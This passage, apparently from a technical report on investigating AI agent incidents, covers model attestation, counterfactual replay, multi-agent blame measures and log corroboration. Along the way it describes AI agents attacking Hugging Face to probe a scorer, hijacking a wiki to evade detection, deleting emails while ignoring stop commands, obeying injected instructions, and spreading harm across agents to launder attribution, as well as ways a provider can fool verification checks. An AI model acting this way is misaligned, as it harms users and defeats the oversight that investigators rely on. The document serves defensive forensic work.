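The provider can produce a proof after the event if it published *c* beforehand and kept the weights, request, settings and seed. Without an earlier commitment, it could choose which weights to present. The provider also needs to commit to the seed, because if it can choose the random numbers freely, it can often find some that would make a different model write the recorded answer.

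Rounding might also leave an honest provider unable to prove a genuine answer if it never planned for proofs. Ong and colleagues point out that most proof systems require the provider to rewrite the model in a restricted form of arithmetic, which can lower the model's quality and rules out the fast software providers normally use. The rewritten model may therefore choose a different token from the one the client received.

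Providers can reduce the work by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a run and then proves a sample of its layers, which made it possible to test Llama-2-70B, though only once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few of them along random paths. A single check may miss a substitution, but repeated checks make it harder for a provider to cheat regularly. The opened part includes some of the weights, so each check reveals a little of the model.

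### Inference fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short summary of a model's internal values, saved while the model writes an answer. Someone with the same weights can later run the text through the model and check for similar values. An ordinary hash wouldn't work because tiny rounding differences between machines would change it completely.

Ong and colleagues therefore use only the largest values, which rounding affects least. Their method, TOPLOC, takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and stores them in 258 bytes, so a 500-token answer needs about 4 kilobytes. The checker recomputes the values and counts how many of the 128 differ noticeably in size. The check fails if more than 38 do.

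In tests, running the same model and prompt on different hardware and software produced at most 28 differences. Changing the system prompt produced at least 67, even when the change only added a short instruction to praise tacos, and using another model produced at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

Checking a text is faster than generating it because the checker can process the whole text at once, while the original model had to write it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of untrusted volunteers' computers. The project used TOPLOC to check the volunteers' work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it. Volunteers could not tell which answers would be checked, so the project saved more time by checking only a random sample.

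Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. That is a serious weakness for the advice case, where the cause was a set of poisoned fine-tuning examples. A hash of the weights, by contrast, would reveal even a one-bit change.

Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could also defeat the check by letting a cheap model write the answer, running the finished text through the advertised model and saving the fingerprints from that run. Those fingerprints would match perfectly, because they show only that the advertised model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

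### Checking the recorded words

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs add a random number *g*ᵢ to each token's score *z*ᵢ and pick the token with the highest total:

total = *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where *T* is the temperature. A checker with the same weights and seed can calculate the same totals. Take the customer-support agent with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking and −1.0 for denying. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives 0.2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the totals are 2.7, 3.25, 1.1 and −0.5, so the agent should escalate. A log that records a denial is 3.75 short of the winning total. Rounding could hardly explain so large a gap, whereas it might explain a gap of 0.01.

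The checker averages these gaps over many tokens. In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98 per cent of the tokens from honest runs matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several kinds of processor. Karvonen and colleagues also have a fingerprint version that detects the 4-bit copy from two tokens, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

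This check adds no work while the model is serving customers, and an investigator can use it on old logs if the seed and weights still exist. At temperature zero, it needs no seed. If the provider cannot supply a seed, the checker can measure how likely the recorded tokens are under the claimed model, but some changes take 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect this way. A provider can also defeat this weaker test by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper copy until the average likelihood looks right.

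The checker needs the model's weights, whether it compares fingerprints or tokens. If the model is proprietary, the check would have to run inside an enclave, or an expert both sides trust would have to do it on the provider's premises.

### Comparing samples from outside

An outsider who has only the answers can compare two collections of them statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service in question. Their test then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as it resembles a second answer from its own source. The test statistic is:

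*D* = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between them)

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match in only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, while identical sources would give about zero. To test whether chance could explain the 6, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the splits give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

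Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the changes they tried, which included quantisation and watermarking. In 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

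The test is much weaker against a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a quantised copy, the test did little better than chance. On smaller models it performed poorly even when every answer came from a quantised copy, which conflicts with the earlier results. Cai and colleagues add that a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Investigators should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary customers' requests.

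*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for providers that occasionally substitute another model. The test runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are compared with what that model would normally write. An honest provider's unusual settings shift all the answers together, so the test adjusts for this shift before counting the answers that still look odd. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The requests for an audit cost less than 16 cents, but the auditor also needs the claimed model's weights and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

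The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test detected it no more than 7 per cent of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. A full update replaces every answer and should be easier to detect, but Mei and colleagues did not test one. In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, their method also flagged a service that adds its own system prompt. That service may have been running the genuine weights, but an investigator would still want to know about the prompt.

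An agent often causes harm through a tool call. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical test to the tools an agent chooses in standard situations. A regulator could test the financial assistant without comparing any prose, by checking how often it executes a transaction instead of asking the client first.

A test on a batch of answers cannot identify the model behind one harmful answer. Outsiders also cannot sample a model that the provider has retired or never released, such as the research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. But they can compare a service's current answers with saved answers it gave earlier, without needing the model's weights. Ordinary logs are unlikely to be enough because they seldom contain ten answers to the same prompt. The advice firm could send the 25 prompts every week and save the answers to help an investigator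 narrow down when the model changed.

Weekly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate have about a 93 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so the firm should repeat any test that finds a difference. A test that finds no difference may have missed one. To claim that a model stayed the same, the investigator needs an equivalence test, such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). Such a test starts from the assumption that the sources differ by more than a chosen margin and measures the evidence against it.

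### Costs, secrecy and timing

| Method | Cost | What it reveals | Use after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | About 3% of output on a busy server | A hash of the weights | Only with a record signed at the time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Seconds to minutes per answer | Usually the model's structure | Yes, if the provider committed to the weights and kept everything needed |
| Fingerprint | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | All the weights, to the checker | Only with a fingerprint saved at the time |
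| Token check | One pass over the text | All the weights, to the checker | Yes, if the weights and usually the seed survive |
| Sampling test | Under $1 in 2024 | Nothing beyond ordinary answers | Only against a model still in service, or with saved samples |

The regulator in the advice case arrived after the provider had updated the model. If the firm saved no samples, the token check is the best remaining option, but it requires the old weights to still exist. The provider would choose which weights to present, but a different model would soon fail to match the recorded answers. A nearly identical copy, fine-tuned without the poisoned examples, would be harder to detect. Weeks of the firm's logs might contain enough tokens to detect it, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test slight fine-tuning.

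Publishing a hash of each release would prevent that substitution with almost no effort. If the provider also kept the old weights and the seeds, an investigator could run the token check years later without special hardware.

### Identity and cause

Proving which model was running does not explain why it behaved as it did. The provider in the advice case fine-tuned its model on poisoned examples, but the resulting weights still have a valid hash. Protected hardware would sign every harmful answer, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed model produced it.

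Knowing which model was running can still rule out some explanations. If the weights and configuration were the same before and during the steering, an update did not cause it, and the investigator can turn to the retrieval store, the prompts and the clients' conversations. If the hash changed on the day the steering began, the update becomes the leading explanation, but someone could have planted a false document on the same day.

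A provider could also prove how it produced the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one step of a common form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take 33 to 67 hours to prove. The proof could show that the poisoned examples were in the training data. To learn whether they caused the fraudulent advice, someone would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without them.

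## Testing what caused the harm when the model cannot be shared

In the financial advice case, a complete log could show that the assistant read a document promoting the fraudulent product and then executed the unauthorised transaction, but not that reading the document caused the transaction. To find out, someone has to rerun the episode without the document and see whether the harm still occurs.

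Many published explanations of agent failures skip this step. A person or an AI model reads the finished transcript and names the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. For example, in ActBench, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, responses from outside services carried the malicious instructions in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, about the same as the 84.6 per cent of all test tasks that used that channel. After adjusting for the type of attack, they could not tell whether the channel made any difference to whether attacks succeeded.

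Readers can also blame the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The last step only carries out the decision made one step earlier, but it looks like the cause. On Who&When, a standard benchmark for identifying the step responsible for a failure, the best AI judges picked the right step about 14 per cent of the time.

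### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test. Under this test, an event is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. If the transaction would not have gone through without the document, the document was a cause. It need not be the only one, since a stricter policy check might also have stopped the transaction.

The test fails when several agents would each have been enough to cause the harm. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had removed any one of them, the others would almost certainly still have got in, so an investigator who applied the test to each agent in turn would clear all 700. Sardianos and colleagues warn that agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would not prevent the harm. They call this attribution laundering.

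Tort law has a broader test called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Suppose agents X and Y both send a bank the same fraudulent instruction, and either instruction would have been enough to cause the harm. X's instruction and a working payment system are together sufficient for the harm, but the payment system alone is not, so X's instruction is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is Y's. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for auditing groups of agents, reports a proof that its causal test agrees with NESS for every kind of incident it studies.

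### Removing one element and replaying

Sardianos and colleagues want the deployer to save the random seed, the other sampling settings, a hash of the model version and every tool response so that the run can be replayed later. When the agent calls a tool during the replay, the software returns the saved response, so no real payment goes out.

Suppose that the firm suspects a forged product notice in its retrieval store, and that it has saved everything it needs. The investigator first defines the harm as any transaction that the client did not authorise. The investigator then runs the recorded request 100 times, and the harm recurs in 96 runs. With only the forged notice removed, it recurs in 12 runs out of 100. Each run uses a new seed, because an exact replay with the original seed would give the same result every time. The calculation is:

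difference = 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84

standard error = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.038

95% interval = 0.84 ± 1.96 × 0.038, or about 0.77 to 0.91

If investigators repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is far from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. The 12 remaining cases show that the harm could also have had another source, such as the model itself or the client's earlier conversations.

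Removing the notice also shortens the text, which might itself change the model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore include a placebo of the same length among their four kinds of test. If replacing the notice with a harmless one of equal length also reduces the harm to about 12 in 100, the forged content was responsible.

Another of their tests keeps the text identical but attributes it to a different source. They cite experiments in which models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it no longer appeared as their own thought. The same method could help show whether Copilot mistook EchoLeak's hidden instructions for the user's. Microsoft could replay the request with those instructions labelled as the user's, then as a stranger's, and compare how often the model complies.

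Editing the text does not undo changes the agent has already made. If the forged notice led the assistant to raise the client's transaction limit, the limit stays raised in a replay that starts after that point. The investigator has to start the replay earlier or reset the limit too.

The saved tool responses may also not cover every call the assistant makes in the rerun. Without the forged notice, the assistant might search for a product it never looked up in the original run, and the record would have no response to that search. The investigator then has to simulate a response or stop the run, and should report how often this happened.

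In the original version of the case, the suspected cause is a set of fine-tuning examples. Only the provider can test this, by fine-tuning a second copy of the model without those examples and sending both copies the same requests. Because fine-tuning involves chance, the provider should train several copies with the examples and several without.

### Checking the replay against the original run

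The interval covers only chance variation between runs. If the replay environment differs from the original one, the result can be precise and wrong.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found such an error in their own replay software. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored each state five times, and compared the copies with the live run. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

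The software had restarted the random number generator from its seed and had not saved how many numbers the live run had already used. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that count, all 24 states matched. Every run had the same final outcome, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the error. They did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

An investigator should therefore replay the episode without changes first and report how closely the replay matches the record. An exact match is the strongest evidence, but it requires control over the servers. Du and Chen got exact matches only with open-weight models on an otherwise idle server that processed one run at a time. On a commercial service, the investigator can usually show only that the replays and the original behave alike on average. One original episode is not enough for that comparison,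 so the deployer would need records of several similar requests.

### Harm caused by several agents

Sardianos and colleagues measure the effect of removing an agent, or a group of agents, *S*, as

*v*(*S*) = *P*(harm) − *P*(harm without *S*)

The other agents can react freely, as they might have in reality. If they complete the harmful act themselves, *v*(*S*) is close to zero.

Suppose agent X pays a fraudulent invoice, and agents Y and Z would have paid it if X had failed. Removing X in a replay makes no difference because Y pays instead. HANSARD therefore also measures a contingent effect, the effect of removing X while keeping selected other events as they were recorded. Y and Z did nothing in the original episode, so the replay keeps them inactive. The invoice then goes unpaid, and X counts as a cause. The report also states that the investigator had to keep two agents inactive to find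 this effect.

Holding events in place does not help if all three agents actually sent the payment instruction. When the investigator removes X, the recorded instructions from Y and Z still go out. The investigator therefore finds no cause by removing one agent at a time, even though removing all three would have prevented the payment.

HANSARD's residual ρ makes such cases visible. It compares the effect of removing all the agents, *A*, with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

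ρ = (*v*(*A*) − Σ *v*({*a*})) / *v*(*A*)

With three interchangeable agents, removing all of them averts the harm but removing only one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the agents instead work in series, with X preparing the payment, Y approving it and Z sending it, removing any one of them averts the harm, so ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2.

A high ρ is a finding about the whole system. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes harm that three companies' agents caused by interacting, though no single agent's output would have caused it. To work out each company's contribution, an investigator needs each agent's log and records of the messages between the agents. A high ρ is not evidence of intent, because engineers often install interchangeable agents to keep a service running if one fails.

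The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the total effect among the agents. For each order in which the agents could be removed one at a time, the agent whose removal averts the harm gets the credit. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When the agents are interchangeable, the last one removed gets the credit, and when they are in series, the first one does. With three agents, each comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so each gets one third in both cases.

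| | Interchangeable agents | Agents in series |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing all three | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Residual ρ | 1 | −2 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An investigator needs both the Shapley value, which shows how to divide the effect, and ρ, which shows whether any agent could have averted the harm alone. Suppose X and Y are interchangeable, but the payment also needs Z. Removing Z averts the harm and removing X or Y alone does not, so ρ is 0. It would also be 0 if Z had acted alone. But the Shapley values of X, Y and Z are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 in the first case and 0, 0 and 1 in the second. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in mixed cases like the first.

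*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) argues mathematically that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing blame that assigns all of it, does not depend on the agents' names, and never lowers an agent's share when that agent contributes more. But the Shapley value averages over many combinations that never occurred, so if X made a payment while Y and Z were only on standby, Y and Z still get a third of the blame each. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a study of recommendation software, makes a similar objection. It also found, however, that when the question was why an item had been included, the control with the highest score was nearly always among those responsible.

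The measures also differ in how many runs they need. With ten agents and 100 runs for each combination, an exact Shapley calculation takes 102,400 runs, while ρ takes 1,200. Investigators can estimate Shapley values from a sample of agent orderings, as Shah does.

### Formal measures and human judgment

*Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared formal measures of responsibility with people's judgments. According to Sardianos and colleagues, who cite the study, none of the measures consistently matched those judgments. HANSARD therefore reports the evidence and the measures but does not produce a verdict.

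One likely reason is that people consider more than causation when they assign fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, also considers intent, the obligation to prevent harm and the capacity to prevent it. A replay provides evidence mainly about causation, and sometimes about the capacity to prevent harm.

The formal definitions also conflict. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) used the card game Goofspiel to test the definition of causation that HANSARD later adopted. The definition often violated two properties that the paper describes as desirable. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method. An expert witness should therefore state which definition produced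 a figure and whether another would change the conclusion.

### Tests of replay methods

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* keeps everything before a chosen step as recorded and has the model rerun the episode from that step many times. If the harm becomes less frequent, the step may have mattered. But the model also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear important. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still significantly changes the outcome.

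Shah tested the method on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another, the harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for the third. The three estimates summed to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91. These results show that the calculations work, but the tests did not use language models or real tools.

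*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well 13 AI models could diagnose actual failures of language models in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each model received the transcripts of 62 failed runs and could replace one action in each run. The software restored the state before that action and checked that every earlier observation matched byte for byte. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. Canale and Soulis scored each diagnosis by the difference in success rates. Without the runs that kept the original action, a model would get credit for failures that the agent might have avoided on a second try.

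The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis note that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the earliest cause. In the advice case, cancelling the transaction at the last moment would prevent the harm but would not show whether the forged notice or the model had caused it.

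Du and Chen compared several methods of dividing responsibility, using teams of AI agents that solved school mathematics problems. They scored each method by how far its division was from the true one, so a perfect score was zero.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| AI judge reading the transcript | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| *Audita*, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

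In at least 95 per cent of the failures, one agent made a mistake and another failed to catch it. A method that identifies only one responsible agent would be incomplete in nearly all of these cases. However, Du and Chen defined true responsibility in much the same way as *Audita* calculates it, which gives their system an advantage. With the smallest of three language models, Shapley values were more accurate than *Audita*.

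In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the AI judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". *Audita* did not name a culprit in any of them. It also correctly handled pairs of incidents that had identical transcripts but different outcomes, because a second command took effect in one and a lock stopped it in the other. A method that reads only transcripts must give the same answer for both, so the investigator also needs records of what happened in the outside world.

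A causal finding can be correct but still unfair to the party it names. In each of 600 further simulations, a malicious participant made an innocent one an actual cause of the harm. *Audita* did not find the innocent participant culpable because it also requires evidence that the participant broke a rule that applied to it.

### When only the provider can run the model

Anyone who can send requests to the right version of a model can run a replay without seeing its weights. If the provider still offers that version, the advice firm can send the saved request 100 times with the forged notice and 100 times without it. The firm can also test its own policy checks and retrieval software without the provider's help.

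Often the provider has changed or retired the model, so it has to run the replay itself. It has an interest in the result, because a finding against the notice would point to the firm's records and away from the model. The firm and the regulator would need several safeguards before they could trust the provider's answer:

- The parties agree in writing what to remove, what counts as harm, how many runs to do and how large a difference would count as a cause. They do this before the first run, so that nobody can choose the most convenient test afterwards.
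- The request and tool responses come from the firm's sealed log, and the firm checks them against its published root.
- The provider proves which model it is running, by one of the methods for model version attestation.
- Both sides contribute random numbers to the seeds after the provider has committed to the model, so that the provider cannot pick favourable ones.
- The provider commits to the output of every run, including the unchanged replays and any that failed, and reports how closely the unchanged ones follow the record.

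An expert trusted by both sides can then repeat a few runs on the provider's premises or in an enclave. Suppose the harm recurs in 96 of 100 runs even without the notice, but the provider reports only 12 so that the firm is blamed. The provider must have falsified at least 84 results. An expert who repeats three runs chosen at random has a 99.7 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. This works if the runs repeat exactly, so the provider should use a dedicated server for the replay. If they do not, the expert has to repeat enough runs to compare the two rates.

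None of these safeguards requires the provider to disclose its weights, but unless the replay takes place in an enclave, the firm may have to give the provider tool responses and internal records it has never shared.

### What a surrogate model can show

If the provider refuses to cooperate, an investigator can experiment on a surrogate, a stand-in for the original model like the one the regulator built in the advice case. The surrogate might be a model trained to imitate the original's answers or a similar open-weight model.

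A surrogate can show that an explanation is possible. If several unrelated models follow the forged notice, the notice could have misled a model of that kind. The investigator can use this result to decide which records to request and which replay to ask the provider to run. If a surrogate does not follow the notice, the investigator learns little, since the original model may have been easier to mislead.

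The size of an effect is even harder to transfer between models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on cooperation games in which researchers replaced most of a model's memory of earlier rounds with an invented history of cooperation. This raised cooperation from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent in one model but had less effect on weaker models.

The regulator could run its surrogate 10,000 times and get a very narrow interval, but the interval would describe only the surrogate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list quantifying the uncertainty in surrogate findings as an open problem. An investigator can test several different surrogates and report how much their results vary, though the original model's results may still fall outside that range.

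### An agent's account of its own actions

An assistant's explanation of why it caused harm is not evidence of the cause, because the model generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context and has no reliable record of the calculation that produced the act. Research that Sardianos and colleagues cite found that models' explanations sometimes omit what determined their behaviour. HANSARD therefore stores these explanations as records of what the agent wrote and never treats them as links in the causal chain.

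Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted deserves more weight, because it can affect what the agent does next. But it may still be incomplete or deliberately misleading. The investigator can test its influence by changing or removing the relevant passage and replaying the episode from there.

A replay could also help settle the disputed motive for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could rerun the test in a closed simulation and explain to the agents exactly how the automated scorer works. If most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues concluded, the attacks should become much less common. If the attacks continued at the same rate, a wish to steal solutions would better explain them.

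### When to make no causal claim

Sardianos and colleagues say the largest gap in their design is how to determine when a replay is valid. For a model available only through a commercial service that may change without notice, they recommend making no causal claim when nobody can estimate the effect of an intervention. The investigator can still describe what the logs contain and recommend repairs.

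The harm may also be too rare to study with the available runs. Suppose it recurs in 3 of 100 unchanged replays and in none of 100 replays without the forged notice. The formula used earlier gives a difference of 0.03 and an interval from about −0.003 to 0.063. The formula is rough for counts this small, but the interval includes zero, so the investigator cannot claim that the notice mattered. If the same proportions held over 1,000 replays of each kind, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.04. The notice would then count as a cause that made a rare event more likely, unless the parties had set a higher threshold in advance.

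If the unchanged replays never reproduce the harm, removing an element cannot make it less frequent. The cause might be something the deployer did not record, in which case more runs will not help, or an unlikely sequence of random choices, which more runs might reproduce.

An unsuccessful search does not clear anyone. HANSARD limits how many events the investigator may hold in place at once, because the number of combinations grows quickly. With a limit of two, for example, the report should state that the investigator found no cause while holding up to two events in place, and should give the number of those combinations that the replays covered.

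## Corroboration between parties, and naming the one responsible

A replay may show that a forged notice caused the fraudulent transaction, but not who put the notice in the firm's retrieval store. It also can't establish whose agent acted if the company that ran the agent denies running it. One company's records seldom settle such questions, so investigators look for corroboration, which is support for a claim from records made independently in different trust domains.

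### Two logs, or one log twice

Suppose an agent has damaged a website, and any of 100 companies might have run it. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the odds that company A did so are 1 to 99. The website's log then turns out to contain an entry that points to A. If A ran the agent, such an entry would appear 95 per cent of the time. If another company ran it, the entry would still appear 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the agent used a false name. The entry is therefore 19 times as likely if A is responsible, and statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds:

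(1 / 99) × 19 = 19 / 99, a probability of 19 / (19 + 99), or 16 per cent

A second company's log, equally reliable and made independently, also points to A:

(1 / 99) × 19 × 19 = 361 / 99, or 78 per cent

If the second company copied its entry from the first, the entry would be there whether or not A was responsible, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 16 per cent.

An investigator often doesn't know whether one record derives from another. If the chance of copying is *c*, the likelihood ratio of the second log is

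(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.95) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.05)

| Evidence against company A | Probability that A is responsible |
|---|---|
| One log | 16% |
| Two logs, certainly independent | 78% |
| Two logs, with a 10% chance that the second is a copy | 56% |
| Two logs, with a 50% chance that the second is a copy | 26% |
| Two logs, the second certainly a copy | 16% |

A one-in-ten chance of copying is enough to remove more than a third of what the second log added.

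Many public accounts of AI incidents repeat other accounts. AI Investigations, an open collection of case files, has an entry on an OpenClaw agent that deleted large numbers of emails from a Meta employee's inbox and ignored her commands to stop. The usual explanation, that the software had shortened the conversation and lost her instruction, is the employee's own reconstruction. Nobody else has examined it, so the articles that repeat it do not corroborate it.

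Automated summaries can also add errors. The OECD's incident monitor has two AI-generated entries on a German wiki that agents took over in 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the event in spring 2024. Both entries mention over 15,000 edits, but their agreement doesn't corroborate that figure because it comes from one group of researchers.

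Records can also depend on each other without any copying. If an agent gives the same false name to two websites, both will faithfully record it.

Log entries written before company A confessed are independent of the confession, even if the website searches its log only afterward. But someone who already knows the answer may find a coincidental match in a large log. The investigator can reduce this risk by asking A for details it left out of its confession, such as the exact time of each visit, before showing A the log.

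### Matching entries between companies

Two logs are easiest to join if both companies record the same identifier for each request. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by content and time, and the two companies' clocks may differ.

An exchange of messages reveals the difference. Suppose the advice firm sends a request at 10:02:14.10 by its own clock and receives the answer at 10:02:15.00. The provider's clock shows the request arriving at 10:02:16.15 and the answer leaving at 10:02:16.95. If both messages took equally long to travel, the provider's clock is ahead by

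((16.15 − 14.10) + (16.95 − 15.00)) / 2 = 2.00 seconds

The firm waited 0.90 seconds and the provider spent 0.80 of them on the answer, so the request and reply took 0.10 seconds in total to travel. Even if one of them took all of that time, the estimated difference between the clocks is wrong by at most 0.05 seconds. The investigator can subtract two seconds from the provider's times to put both logs on one clock. Because clocks drift, the investigator needs to repeat the calculation for requests throughout the period. The same calculation could also show whether clocks explain any of the difference between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's times for the takeover on Modal.

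Accurate times are especially important when the evidence is a network address. A cloud company may assign the same address to one customer in the morning and another in the afternoon, so a clock that is wrong by an hour could lead an investigator to the wrong customer.

### Signed receipts and PeerReview

Suppose the firm's log contains a request that is missing from the provider's. Either the provider deleted it or the firm invented it, and neither log can settle which. Signed receipts can. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built them into *PeerReview*, a system that holds computers accountable when different organisations run them. Between the firm and the provider, it would work like this:

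1. The firm adds the request to its hash-chained log. It sends the request with a signed copy of the log's latest hash.
2. The provider checks that this hash covers the request, then records the request in its own log.
3. The provider returns a receipt, which contains the latest hash of its own log and its signature.
4. The firm keeps the receipt. If none arrives, it asks other participants to demand one.

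The provider can no longer remove the request from its log unnoticed, because the log would not match the hash the provider signed. The firm can't invent a request either, because it would have no receipt for it. Receipts also show the order of events when the clocks are wrong, because the provider can't acknowledge a request before receiving it.

In *PeerReview*, each participant is audited by several others. (The paper calls these auditors witnesses, but they are not recording components like HANSARD's.) The auditors collect the hashes that the participant has signed, obtain its log and run a correct copy of its program on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the auditors expose the participant and publish evidence that anyone can check. If the participant refuses to answer, they list it only as suspected. An honest participant can always clear itself by answering,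 and the auditors can never produce valid evidence against it.

These guarantees require at least one honest auditor for each participant and a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Commercial language models usually don't meet the second requirement. The firm and the provider can still exchange receipts to prove what passed between them, then use a replay to investigate the cause.

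A single missing receipt proves little, because a network failure can lose the last message of any exchange. Two colluding companies can also issue receipts for events that never happened. Sardianos and colleagues say that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within its own trust domain. A design can only expose the lie as a contradiction with another domain's records, and that requires someone outside the collusion.

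Receipts also don't help with uninvited agents, which have no reason to ask for them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, wants AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. Signed requests would achieve this for agents that follow the rules.

### What MCP and A2A leave out

Most agents reach other companies' systems through common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find and call each other. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed both protocols as they stood in April 2026.

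Under MCP, each tool logs its own calls, and no common trail links a user's request to all the calls that followed. A call also carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy check that authorised it. In the advice case, the payment tool could record that the assistant ordered the transfer, but not which client's instruction the assistant was following, if any. An agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a further check, so its login doesn't show that anyone approved its use of the payment tool in particular.

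Under A2A, an agent has an agent card, a public file that gives its name, skills and address. The operator writes the card and may sign it to show that nobody has altered it, but no third party confirms which model the agent runs or how it behaves. A false name on a signed card would mislead every company that recorded it.

Corroboration is harder still in longer chains. When one organisation's agent delegates a task to a second organisation's agent, which passes it to a third, no standard ensures that the three logs refer to the same events or use compatible formats. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down the chain. Sardianos and colleagues say that MCP has no audit function and that A2A supplies only an identifier for matching related records. An identifier helps to match logs that haven't been falsified,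 but it can't replace a receipt because either side can add one afterwards.

Many companies cannot tell their own agents apart. In a survey by the software vendor Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared access keys. A provider's log can link a shared key to the organisation but not to the agent that used it, so an investigator may be able to identify the principal but would not know which agent to replay.

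### Evidentiary tiers and readiness levels

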